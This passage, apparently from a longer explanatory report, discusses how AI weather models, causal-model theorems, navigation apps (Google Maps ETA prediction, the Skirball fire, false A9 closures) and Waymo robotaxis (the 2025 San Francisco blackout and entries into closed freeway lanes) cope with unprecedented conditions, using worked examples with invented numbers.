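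Storms outside the tropics did not help the model, even though many of them had equally low pressure and were in the training data throughout. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature differences between air masses. The model could transfer what it had learned only from storms that worked in a similar way, so similar pressure was not enough.

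Dubai's record rainfall in April 2024 is a real case of such transfer. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that two AI models forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the highest amount in their training data for the region. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of how AI models forecast the rain, attributes their success to similar events elsewhere in the world. A model with global records can learn from those events, even though the rain was a first occurrence for Dubai.

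More recent results give a less bleak general picture than the cyclone experiment alone. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found that three AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and that their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object that these models each gave a single forecast, which tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a test looks only at days that turned out to be extreme, even a perfect average will seem too moderate.

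Four AI models that forecast a range of outcomes beat a leading physics-based system on local heat and cold records set in 2022, at almost every lead time and almost every margin by which the record was broken. Their advantage for wind shrank as records became more extreme. A local record can be ordinary weather somewhere else, so this result is compatible with the failure that Sun and colleagues found when they removed strong cyclones worldwide from the training data.

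*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with that failure. Its rainfall generator trained without the 96 most extreme storm windows in the data, including Hurricane Harvey, and still produced storms well into the missing range. However, the generator received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that an extreme storm is coming.

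Cyclone forecasting has improved quickly. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that forecasts a cyclone's path, strength and size as well as leading operational models do a day or more later. Its training data includes a worldwide database of past cyclones, so it shows what a model can do with the examples that Sun and colleagues removed.

### Does coping with new conditions require a model of causes?

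The queue model beat the decision tree because it described what makes drivers wait. Many researchers conclude more generally that any system able to cope with new conditions must have a model of causes. The case for this draws on economics and mathematics.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected to governments' use of statistical models of past data to forecast the effects of new policies. He argued that the relations in these models depended on how people had behaved under the old policies. People act partly on what they expect, so a new policy changes their behaviour and with it those relations. For example, households spend more of a tax cut if they expect it to last. A model fitted to temporary cuts will therefore underestimate the effect of a permanent one, even if its data is perfect.

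The town could make the same mistake with its road charge. If it tries out the charge for a week, most drivers will complain but pay. Once the charge is permanent, some will share cars or look for a job on their own side of town. The trial does measure how drivers respond to a week's charge, but the council needs to know how they will respond to a permanent one.

Lucas's argument shows that a relation learned from records can fail after a policy change, not that it must. Lucas accepted that the models he criticised could forecast well in the short term. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) searched the economic literature and found virtually no evidence that the problem mattered empirically. The argument also applies only where people respond to what they expect, so it does not apply to an event such as an underpass flooding.

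### The theorem on robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model here consists of a diagram showing which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

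Suppose staff light a sign above the ring road on match nights. In the records, the lit sign and traffic jams occur together, so a routing system could base its forecast on either the sign or the fixture list. If staff forget the sign one night, or switch it on as a test, a system that relies on the sign makes a bad decision. To decide well under every such change, a system has to treat the match as the cause of the jam and the sign as irrelevant.

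The proof derives an agent's causal model from its decisions. Say the ring road takes 10 minutes when clear and 40 when jammed, while the route through town always takes 20. An agent that minimises average journey time should choose the town route once the chance of a jam exceeds one in three. An experimenter varies the probability of a match and records the probability at which the agent changes route. Suppose jams happen only after matches and the agent changes route at 37 per cent. Then 0.37 times the chance that a match causes a jam must equal one third, so the agent is acting as if 90 per cent of matches cause a jam. Similar experiments on the other variables reveal the rest of the causal model.

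The model can still be recovered if the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best possible, but its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

However, the theorem requires the agent to decide well under an extremely wide range of changes. Any variable may be fixed or have its values altered, and the agent must also handle every random mixture of such changes. For the ring road, this includes a sign that is always on and a match every night of the year. No deployed system has to cope with all of these changes. A system that faces only a few kinds of change needs, at most, the parts of the causal model that matter for those changes. For example, a one-row table that keeps through traffic off the ring road on match nights still works when a match moves to a Tuesday, though it contains very little about causes.

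The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the conditions that determine how well they turn out. Routing software violates this assumption whenever its detours cause new jams. The theorem applies to decisions the agent makes after adapting to a change, but it doesn't specify how the agent found out about the change. For the road charge, the agent could find out from the council's notice.

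Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a causal model and a description of the change are enough to work out a good decision. But a system often can't learn the causal model from ordinary records. If the sign has always been on during matches and off at other times, the records fit "the match causes the jam" and "the sign causes the jam" equally well. To tell them apart, the system needs a match night when the staff forgot to turn on the sign, a deliberate experiment, or information from someone who knows how the sign works.

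### General agents and implicit models

A later theorem considers a variety of goals instead of a variety of changes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve many different goals, including goals that take many steps, must contain a *world model*, meaning the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the agent's action. The model's maximum error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, so it is ten times smaller when the goals are a hundred times longer. Agents that pursue only one-step goals don't need a world model.

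This result helps less with first occurrences than its title might suggest, because it applies to an environment that follows the same rules throughout and that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment. But an agent can predict traffic exactly under today's rules and still be unable to predict how many drivers will avoid a new two-pound charge.

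Neither theorem requires an engineer to build a causal model or the agent to store one in a recognisable form. Both proofs recover the model from the agent's behaviour, so it may exist only implicitly, spread across the millions of numbers in a neural network. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one.

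Such a broad definition makes the claim that robust systems need causal models easier to accept but less useful in practice. An operator can check whether a routing system has the right implicit model of road charges only by testing its decisions under different charges and comparing them with correct answers from another source.

FourCastNet shows that a model can also forecast fairly well without getting the physics right. Sun and colleagues found that, within about 200 kilometres of the centre, its cyclones did not satisfy gradient-wind balance, a law that links the wind around a storm to differences in pressure. The version trained on all the data was no closer to satisfying this law than the version trained without strong cyclones, yet only the first forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the second version failed mainly because its training data lacked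 comparable storms, and that forcing the model to satisfy the law might not have fixed this.

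## What do navigation apps miss when conditions on the road change?

The routing system in the hypothetical town uses only live car speeds. Real navigation apps also use records of past traffic and reports of closures, so they can steer drivers away from some jams before they form. But speeds don't always show that a road has become dangerous or impassable, and the reports that should cover these cases can be late or wrong.

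### How Google Maps predicts arrival times

Current speeds predict traffic well for the first few kilometres of a 40-minute drive but poorly for the last few. Google Maps therefore combines live speeds from phones with the usual pattern for each road. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) gives the example of a Californian freeway where cars usually travel at 65 miles per hour between six and seven in the morning, but at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon.

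Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021), in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, describe the system that Google built with its sister company DeepMind ("ETA" stands for estimated time of arrival). In 2020 and 2021 it worked like this:

1. Google divided roads into segments, on average 50 to 100 metres long, and joined about 20 connected segments along a common route into a *supersegment*. About a million supersegments covered most freeways, main roads and popular short cuts. Quieter streets had simpler models.
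2. For each segment, the software collected live speeds from the past 34 minutes. It also collected historical speeds, which were averages over the past 17 weeks for the same time of day and day of the week. The historical speeds extended almost an hour ahead, so they included any rush hour that was about to start.
3. A *graph neural network* turned these numbers into one travel time for the supersegment. A graph is a set of points with links between them. Here each point was a segment, and links joined segments that connect. The network updated its numbers for each segment using those of its neighbours, so a queue on one segment could raise the predicted time for the segment behind it.
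4. Separate networks predicted the travel time for a car entering the supersegment now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes.
5. For a whole route, the software worked through the supersegments in order. If the first took four minutes, the car would enter the second in four minutes, so the software used a value between the "now" and "10 minutes" predictions.

Derrow-Pinion and colleagues compared the network with two simple methods, one using only live speeds and the other using only historical averages. The table shows the typical error in seconds (root mean squared error, which weights large errors more heavily) for supersegments of roughly two kilometres.

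| City | Live, now | Historical, now | Network, now | Live, in 1 hour | Historical, in 1 hour | Network, in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 42 | 48 | 37 | 70 | 52 | 47 |
| Los Angeles | 48 | 53 | 40 | 79 | 60 | 50 |
| Tokyo | 64 | 64 | 52 | 81 | 68 | 60 |
| Singapore | 45 | 58 | 37 | 76 | 61 | 51 |

For a car entering the road now, live speeds predicted travel times better than historical averages in three of the four cities and equally well in Tokyo. For predictions an hour ahead, historical averages did better in all four. A neural network that used the links between road segments beat both methods. A simpler network that ignored those links came within a second of it, so most of the improvement came from combining the data well.

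Google's current documentation for Roads Management Insights, a traffic-data product, describes a similar balance. Predictions use live data for nearby segments and rely more on historical patterns for more distant segments and for roads with few live signals. The documentation doesn't specify the model. *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (Wang, 2026) also describes a mix of live information from users and historical data.

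Derrow-Pinion and colleagues count rush hours among the future events the system must anticipate, though a rush hour is a seasonal pattern already present in the historical averages. The network's inputs did not include sports schedules or roadworks. According to Lau, Google Maps uses notices of closures and restrictions at a different stage, when it chooses a route.

### The 2020 lockdowns

Lau reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50 per cent when lockdowns began in early 2020. Live speeds reflected the drop at once, but historical averages still reflected traffic before the lockdowns. A forecast that relied on those averages for the later part of a journey would have included jams that no longer formed.

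Google responded by prioritizing traffic patterns from the last two to four weeks and giving less weight to older ones. A month into a lockdown, 13 weeks of a 17-week average would still predate the lockdown.

The new weighting shortened the period of bad forecasts, but it could not help on the first day of a lockdown. It was also not introduced immediately, since Lau described it as recent in September 2020, about half a year after the first lockdowns.

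Reopening posed the same problem in reverse. Suppose a government announces that schools will reopen on Monday after two months of closure. The last four weeks of data include no school-run traffic, so a forecast based on them will underestimate Monday morning's traffic. Data from before the lockdown would be a better guide, but the new weighting gives it less influence. To use the older data at the right time, the system would need the reopening date.

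### The Skirball fire

Historical averages were the weak point in the lockdowns. In Los Angeles in December 2017, live traffic was misleading too.

On 6 December 2017, the Skirball fire shut Interstate 405, a major freeway in the west of Los Angeles. According to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), officials said that apps had sent some drivers who were trying to avoid the fire into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. The Los Angeles Police Department warned drivers not to use the apps to leave the fire zone.

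USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) describes how a reporter covering the fires used Waze to find a route to the Getty Center museum. Waze, a Google-owned navigation app that relies heavily on information from its drivers, suggested back streets through Bel Air. A police officer was stopping cars at one of the turns because the road led to the fire, but the app showed neither the closure nor the fire. Another driver complained that Waze had suggested a route through the fire to save him eight minutes.

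Routing software normally treats light traffic as a sign that a road is clear, which is usually right. But during an evacuation, streets are empty because nobody should drive there. The invented numbers below illustrate how the software's inference can fail.

| | Quiet and open | Quiet and closed | Chance that a quiet street is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 streets on an ordinary morning | 600 | 2 | 99.7% |
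| 100 streets near the fire | 4 | 60 | 6% |

Near the fire, police have evacuated 60 of the 100 streets, and traffic from the freeway has filled 36 of the other 40. Every busy street is open, so a driver would be safer following the traffic than avoiding it.

An evacuated street may also have no phones on it. Software that falls back on historical data, as Google now describes, would then assign the street its usual speed.

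Nobody has published the calculations behind the routes, so it is an inference that empty streets influenced them, and LAist presents it only as a possibility. The app may instead have chosen Bel Air's back streets because they are an obvious detour whenever the freeway is blocked. Residents along that stretch had complained for years that Waze filled their narrow roads with traffic. Under either explanation, the app lacked the crucial information that the police had closed the streets.

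Traffic outside the stadium eventually slows down, and the routing system then corrects itself. But an evacuated street stays quiet until the evacuation ends, so traffic speeds there may never show that anything is wrong. Processing the speed data faster would not have revealed the evacuation.

Waze told USA Today that on any given day it would have shown the affected neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two. Its spokesperson, Chelsea Russo, said the company had worked hard on Wednesday afternoon to update its maps and that the police warning relied on information from that morning. By Thursday the app included closures on about 110 road segments in the fire area. Inverse's *California Fires* (2017) reports about 443 by Friday afternoon, which may include new closures as well as older ones that were entered late. Waze said in a statement that the process "worked as efficiently as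 it could".

A delay of an hour or two is tolerable for roadworks that will last a month, but not for a fast-moving fire. Some of the delay arose before any data reached Waze. City transport officials told LAist that closure reports went through several checks, starting with officers on the ground, before the city passed them on. Nobody sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. One user complained that Waze blocked him from reporting the freeway closure because he wasn't in the area. A rule like this guards against false reports, but it also blocks reports from people who have heard about a fire on the news and stayed away.

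Google itself had some of the missing information. On Thursday, USA Today found that a Google web search for particular fires brought up a map of where they had spread, based on public data. Directions in Google Maps and Waze included nothing about the fires.

### Closure feeds

Public authorities often know about a closure before it affects any car, and they can share this information with navigation apps through a data feed. According to Lau, Google Maps was already using local government data on construction and other restrictions in 2020, along with drivers' reports of closed lanes and broken-down vehicles.

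In July 2026 Esri, which makes the ArcGIS mapping software, gave organisations that record road closures in ArcGIS a more direct way to send them to Google Maps and Waze, through a programme called Waze for Cities (Mitchell, *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*). More than 100 communities were already sharing closures through Esri's wider scheme. Closure data usually includes the location and expected duration, and often the cause or a suggested detour.

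A feed like this lets the app anticipate planned work. If the council enters tonight's closure at noon, the app can route drivers around the road as soon as it closes, so they don't have to discover the barrier for themselves. The app still has to estimate how the closure will affect other roads.

A feed of road closures is less helpful in a fire. Los Angeles already shared closures with Waze in 2017, and a faster link would not have shortened the checks that came before sharing. A list of closed roads is also less useful than the border of an evacuation zone, because an app can use the border to avoid every street inside it, including those no officer has reached yet.

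Apps also need to know when a closure or hazard has ended. According to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026), Google Maps normally asks other users to confirm a hazard that a driver has reported, and removes the report if nobody does. In October 2026 this rule stopped working properly in some places, including Chicago, and reports stayed on the map for hours or days.

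### False closures and false jams

In September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a major road through Perthshire in Scotland, as closed when it was open. Drawing on a BBC report, deCourville (2026) writes in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* that the app sent drivers along a single-lane road through villages such as Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig. Traffic in both directions soon overwhelmed the road, and several drivers had to reverse to get out. Residents of three villages could not leave their homes, according to Loupia (2026) in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*.

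Google said that it had fixed the problem, but users reported trouble for days afterwards. deCourville gives no cause for the error. The Courier reported a similar error during earlier roadworks on the A9, when Google Maps diverted drivers through another Perthshire village, Almondbank, although the road stayed open throughout. In 2025 the app wrongly showed roads across Germany as closed. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed* said only that its information came from sources including outside companies, public bodies and users, and that Google was reviewing the problem.

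In principle, an app can use live speeds to detect a false report of a road closure. If phones keep moving along the A9 at normal speed, the road is almost certainly open. This check becomes less reliable as more drivers follow the diversion, because fewer phones remain on the road to provide speeds. It doesn't help on a back street that has few cars at any time.

Operators can also require more proof of a closure, but real closures then take longer to appear, as in Los Angeles in 2017. The right balance depends on how much harm each error can do. A false closure on the A9 blocked villages for a weekend, while a missed closure in Bel Air could have sent someone into a fire. An app could reasonably accept an evacuation notice on less evidence than a notice of roadworks.

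The data that navigation apps collect can also be false. deCourville recalls that in February 2020 a German artist tricked Google Maps into showing a traffic jam by reporting a location from 99 phones. Pooling data from many phones does little to prevent this when one person controls most of the phones on a street.

### When advice changes the traffic

Even a correct forecast can become wrong if enough drivers act on it. Suppose 1,000 drivers are leaving the stadium. The ring road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 20 drivers who use it. The route through town takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 20 drivers who use it.

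| Drivers on ring road | Drivers through town | Ring road, minutes | Town route, minutes | Average, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 550 | 450 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 39.75 |

When all 1,000 drivers are on the ring road, the app's 20-minute estimate for the town route is correct for a single driver who switches. If the app sends all 1,000 through town, that route takes 70 minutes. With 600 drivers on the ring road and 400 on the town route, nobody can save time by switching. Moving another 50 drivers into town gives the lowest average travel time, but the town route then takes five minutes longer than the ring road.

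*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) studied this effect in simulated cities, raising the share of drivers who followed a navigation service from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The other drivers took a slightly randomised version of the fastest route. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions only when few drivers used them, and the benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as more joined. One likely reason is that the services recommend much less varied routes than drivers choose for themselves. Different services recommended routes that were 68 to 97 per cent similar.

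Google has tested a remedy in ten large US cities. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration*, and their team published it in *Nature Cities* as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. In each city, the team picked about 100 regularly congested road segments and added a penalty to them in Google Maps' route calculations, so that the app recommended other routes with similar travel times.

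For six months the team switched whole cities between the altered and normal versions from one day to the next. Randomly choosing individual drivers would have given a misleading comparison, because a driver who leaves a busy road also speeds up the trips of those who stay on it.

The altered version changed the recommended route for fewer than 2 per cent of trips. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2 per cent, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent, or 0.5 per cent at the busiest times. This saves a driver only about six seconds on a half-hour journey, but people who didn't use the app gained as well.

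The team chose the segments based on past congestion, so the method spreads out traffic at known bottlenecks. A street that jams for the first time after a cup final would not have been chosen.

Alternating the two versions could also help check forecasts. When an app predicts a jam and diverts drivers, the diversion itself can change that day's speeds, so checking whether the jam would have formed anyway requires data from comparable days when the app left drivers on their usual routes.

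## Why did robotaxis stop in a blackout and enter closed freeway lanes?

When a navigation app recommends a closed street, the driver can see the barrier and turn round. A *robotaxi*, a taxi with no driver, has to recognise the barrier itself. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. In December 2025, many of its cars stopped at junctions in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights. In 2026, others drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, and this kept happening after Waymo changed the software.

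### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday afternoon, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune. PG&E said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

Waymo's cars already treated a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where every car halts and drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some junctions a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for a reply. The staff send advice on the safest action, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains, but they don't steer the car, which usually drives on once it has the advice.

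Waymo (2026) set out the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops. Some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams from the outage.

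### Why the requests piled up

A procedure that works in a small outage can fail in a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet makes 16,000 signal crossings an hour, its cars send remote staff a request at 5 per cent of dark signals, and the staff can answer 400 requests an hour. Real figures are hard to find. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

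| Share of crossings with a dark signal | Requests an hour | Initial growth of the backlog, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 0 |
| 25% | 200 | 0 |
| 50% | 400 | 0 |
| 75% | 600 | 200 |
| 100% | 800 | 400 |

In the smallest outage the staff use 4 per cent of their capacity, so anyone reviewing that day would conclude the procedure works well. It keeps working until half of all crossings are dark, after which requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In a total outage the backlog grows by 400 requests an hour.

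The backlog then grows more slowly, because a waiting car crosses no signals and sends no new requests. If the fleet has 800 cars and each crosses 20 signals an hour while moving, the backlog levels off at 400 cars, because the 400 still moving send 400 requests an hour, which is all the staff can handle. By then half the fleet is stopped at dark junctions, and each stopped car waits an hour for an answer.

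Delays grow when robotaxis block one another, as Smith points out some did in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis published by Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. A blocked car can't act on an answer until the car in front has received one too. Smith also suspects that robotaxi companies have poor systems for sorting requests once these exceed capacity, which could lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

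The example doesn't explain why requests surged at five o'clock. If they simply followed the number of dark signals, they should have peaked at about three, and Waymo gives no reason for the later surge in its filing. One guess is that nightfall, heavier traffic or police officers directing cars by hand made more junctions hard for the robotaxis to interpret.

### Was the blackout a first occurrence?

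Waymo's cars had encountered dark signals before, and the company says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. But the fleet had not encountered so many dark signals at the same time. Cars normally request help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a confusing junction, so the requests are spread over the day. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same reason to request help.

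Waymo called this a "novel challenge" in its filing. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Both descriptions are defensible. Nobody could have predicted the date of the substation fire, but Waymo's staff could still have multiplied the fleet's crossings by its request rate and compared the result with the number of people answering requests.

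SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, describes an earlier warning sign, an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders five times that day and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

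### Blocked emergency vehicles

During the December blackout, a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, although the city had already told robotaxi companies twice to avoid the area. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes.

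The hotline had the same weakness as the confirmation procedure, because the blackout that stranded the cars also caused the surge of calls about them. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because cars already stuck still needed an answer or a person to move them. SFCTA says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have stopped the service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

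How much harm the cars did is uncertain. SFMTA concedes that it can't easily separate the cars' effect from the blackout's, and that most of the day's extra emergency calls were unrelated to the cars. But city staff were too busy to record everything. A Waymo representative told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City fire records list three. In one, a car was already in the way when the first crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., so the five o'clock surge can't have caused all the problems.

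Each car's fallback was to stop and wait, which is cautious for one car at a junction but dangerous when a street full of cars does it. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not qualify as Level 4 automation, in which the car can reach a safe state without human help. It would instead be Level 3, in which a person has to be ready to take over.

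### Information about regional outages

Waymo's two main fixes are an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way for staff to tell cars that a region is blacked out. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, says cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

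The alert is still a reaction, though a faster one, because it depends on a surge that has already begun. The regional message helps a car that has not yet reached a dark signal more, because it tells the car about the blackout before the car's own measurements change. A single dark signal might be a broken lamp or a camera error, but in a known blackout the car should expect dark signals and has less to confirm.

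The message may still be a reaction for the fleet as a whole if staff mark the region only after the first cars have reported dark signals, which is too late to warn those cars. Information from the power company can reach even the first cars in time.

Suppose a message in the invented fleet meant that only 1 per cent of dark crossings led to a request, instead of 5 per cent. A total outage would then produce 160 requests an hour, which the same staff could handle easily. They could cope with any share below 2.5 per cent.

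But a message about an outage helps only if it reaches the cars. The December outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios, and several experts at first blamed lost connections for the stoppages. Waymo later blamed the backlog. As Smith notes, a complete loss of wireless communication would have left the cars without any remote help. It would also have stopped a message about the outage from reaching them.

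Data about a blackout also doesn't show what is happening at a particular junction. In December police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and it is wrong to treat a junction as a four-way stop when an officer is directing traffic. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over how its cars handled this kind of situation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

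An earthquake would combine dark traffic signals with blocked roads and a surge in emergency calls. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake after a failure in a blackout. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city.

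### Closed freeway lanes

Most freeway roadworks are planned in advance, so notice of them should be easier to get than notice of the unplanned blackout. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cover the later ones.

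| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Limits on freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | New limits, a recall of 3,871 cars and new software from 16 June. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June |
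| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered coned-off lanes | Freeway rides suspended nationwide after California's order of 11 November, then a second recall |

Elliot Slade, a San Francisco passenger, said of a Waymo ride along Highway 101 in May, "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Police followed the car.

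According to NHTSA's report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone in some of the spring incidents, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway. The second cause resembles the mistake navigation apps may have made with Bel Air's evacuated streets. An empty lane is normally safe to move into, but a lane behind cones is empty because people are working there.

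The June repair addressed both causes by combining better perception with advance notice. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks earlier and give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Even with a reliable closure feed, a car needs to recognize construction zones itself, because crews start late or move their cones during the night.

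Perception matters even more when a closure is unscheduled, as in a police operation on 6 November. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes how California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while debris was cleared from the road. A Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, and officers closed the gap. According to Rivers, the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder. The patrol cars were there to stop traffic, unlike many stationary vehicles, which a car should go around. No road authority could have listed this closure the day before.

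### What recurrence after a correction shows

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard". The DMV cited the Interstate 280 incident and three cars that had entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said these incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to the 18 May incidents.

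Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody had been hurt, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The recurrence doesn't prove that the June repair was useless, because a fleet that drives more on freeways encounters more closures, and the number it enters can rise even if the chance of entering any one of them falls. Measuring the repair's effect would require knowing how many closures the cars entered and how many they passed correctly, both before and after it.

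The recurrence shows that the repair left part of the problem in place, and that whatever checks Waymo made before it returned to the freeways on 25 June were too weak to reveal this. Roadworks differ in layout, lighting and signs, so a fix designed for the closures that caused trouble in spring can work on those and still fail on the ones that crews set up in autumn.

By the rule of three, a short quiet period after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked. If cars enter closed lanes on an average of one night a month and a repair changes nothing, there is a 37 per cent chance that the next month will pass without an incident. It is better to count nights or closures than cars. The seven entries of 18 May were not independent mistakes, because all the cars ran similar software, and a row of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next.

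In November NHTSA asked whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to keep Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the update.

On 19 November Waymo filed its second recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars. At the end of the month it had no final repair. Its interim remedy was to keep driverless cars off freeways, though it was still testing cars there with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will lift its ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work, but has given no date.

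### Average safety and rare failures

Waymo's strongest defence is its crash record. Over its driverless miles, it reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. California's order leaves the cars on city streets, where replacing them with human drivers would lead to more injuries on an ordinary day if the comparison is sound.

However, the comparison is of little use for judging the failures in this section. A count of injury crashes doesn't include a robotaxi that delays an ambulance or one that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone. The comparison also combines city streets with freeways, so the overall figure can hide a problem on freeways.

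Rare days have little weight in an average. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100, which is 82 per cent fewer. Now suppose a disaster strikes on one day in 1,000, and on that day the fleet crashes at 20 times the usual human rate. If it drives equally far every day, its average rises from 18 to about 20, still 80 per cent below the human figure.

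A crash rate per mile also doesn't show what happens when many cars fail together. Other drivers can steer around one stalled car, but several at the same junction can close it. SFMTA therefore wants emergency requirements to grow with the size of a company's fleet. If the invented fleet doubles and its remote staff does not, the backlog starts to build when a quarter of crossings are dark instead of half, even though each car drives as well as before.

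## How do demand forecasts handle holidays, promotions and a pandemic?

Shops, delivery companies and power suppliers must forecast demand because they order stock, hire drivers and schedule power stations ahead of time. Many of the largest swings in demand come on dates known in advance. A forecast can still miss them if the model isn't given a calendar, or if its records contain too few examples of those dates to measure their effect.

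### Holidays that move

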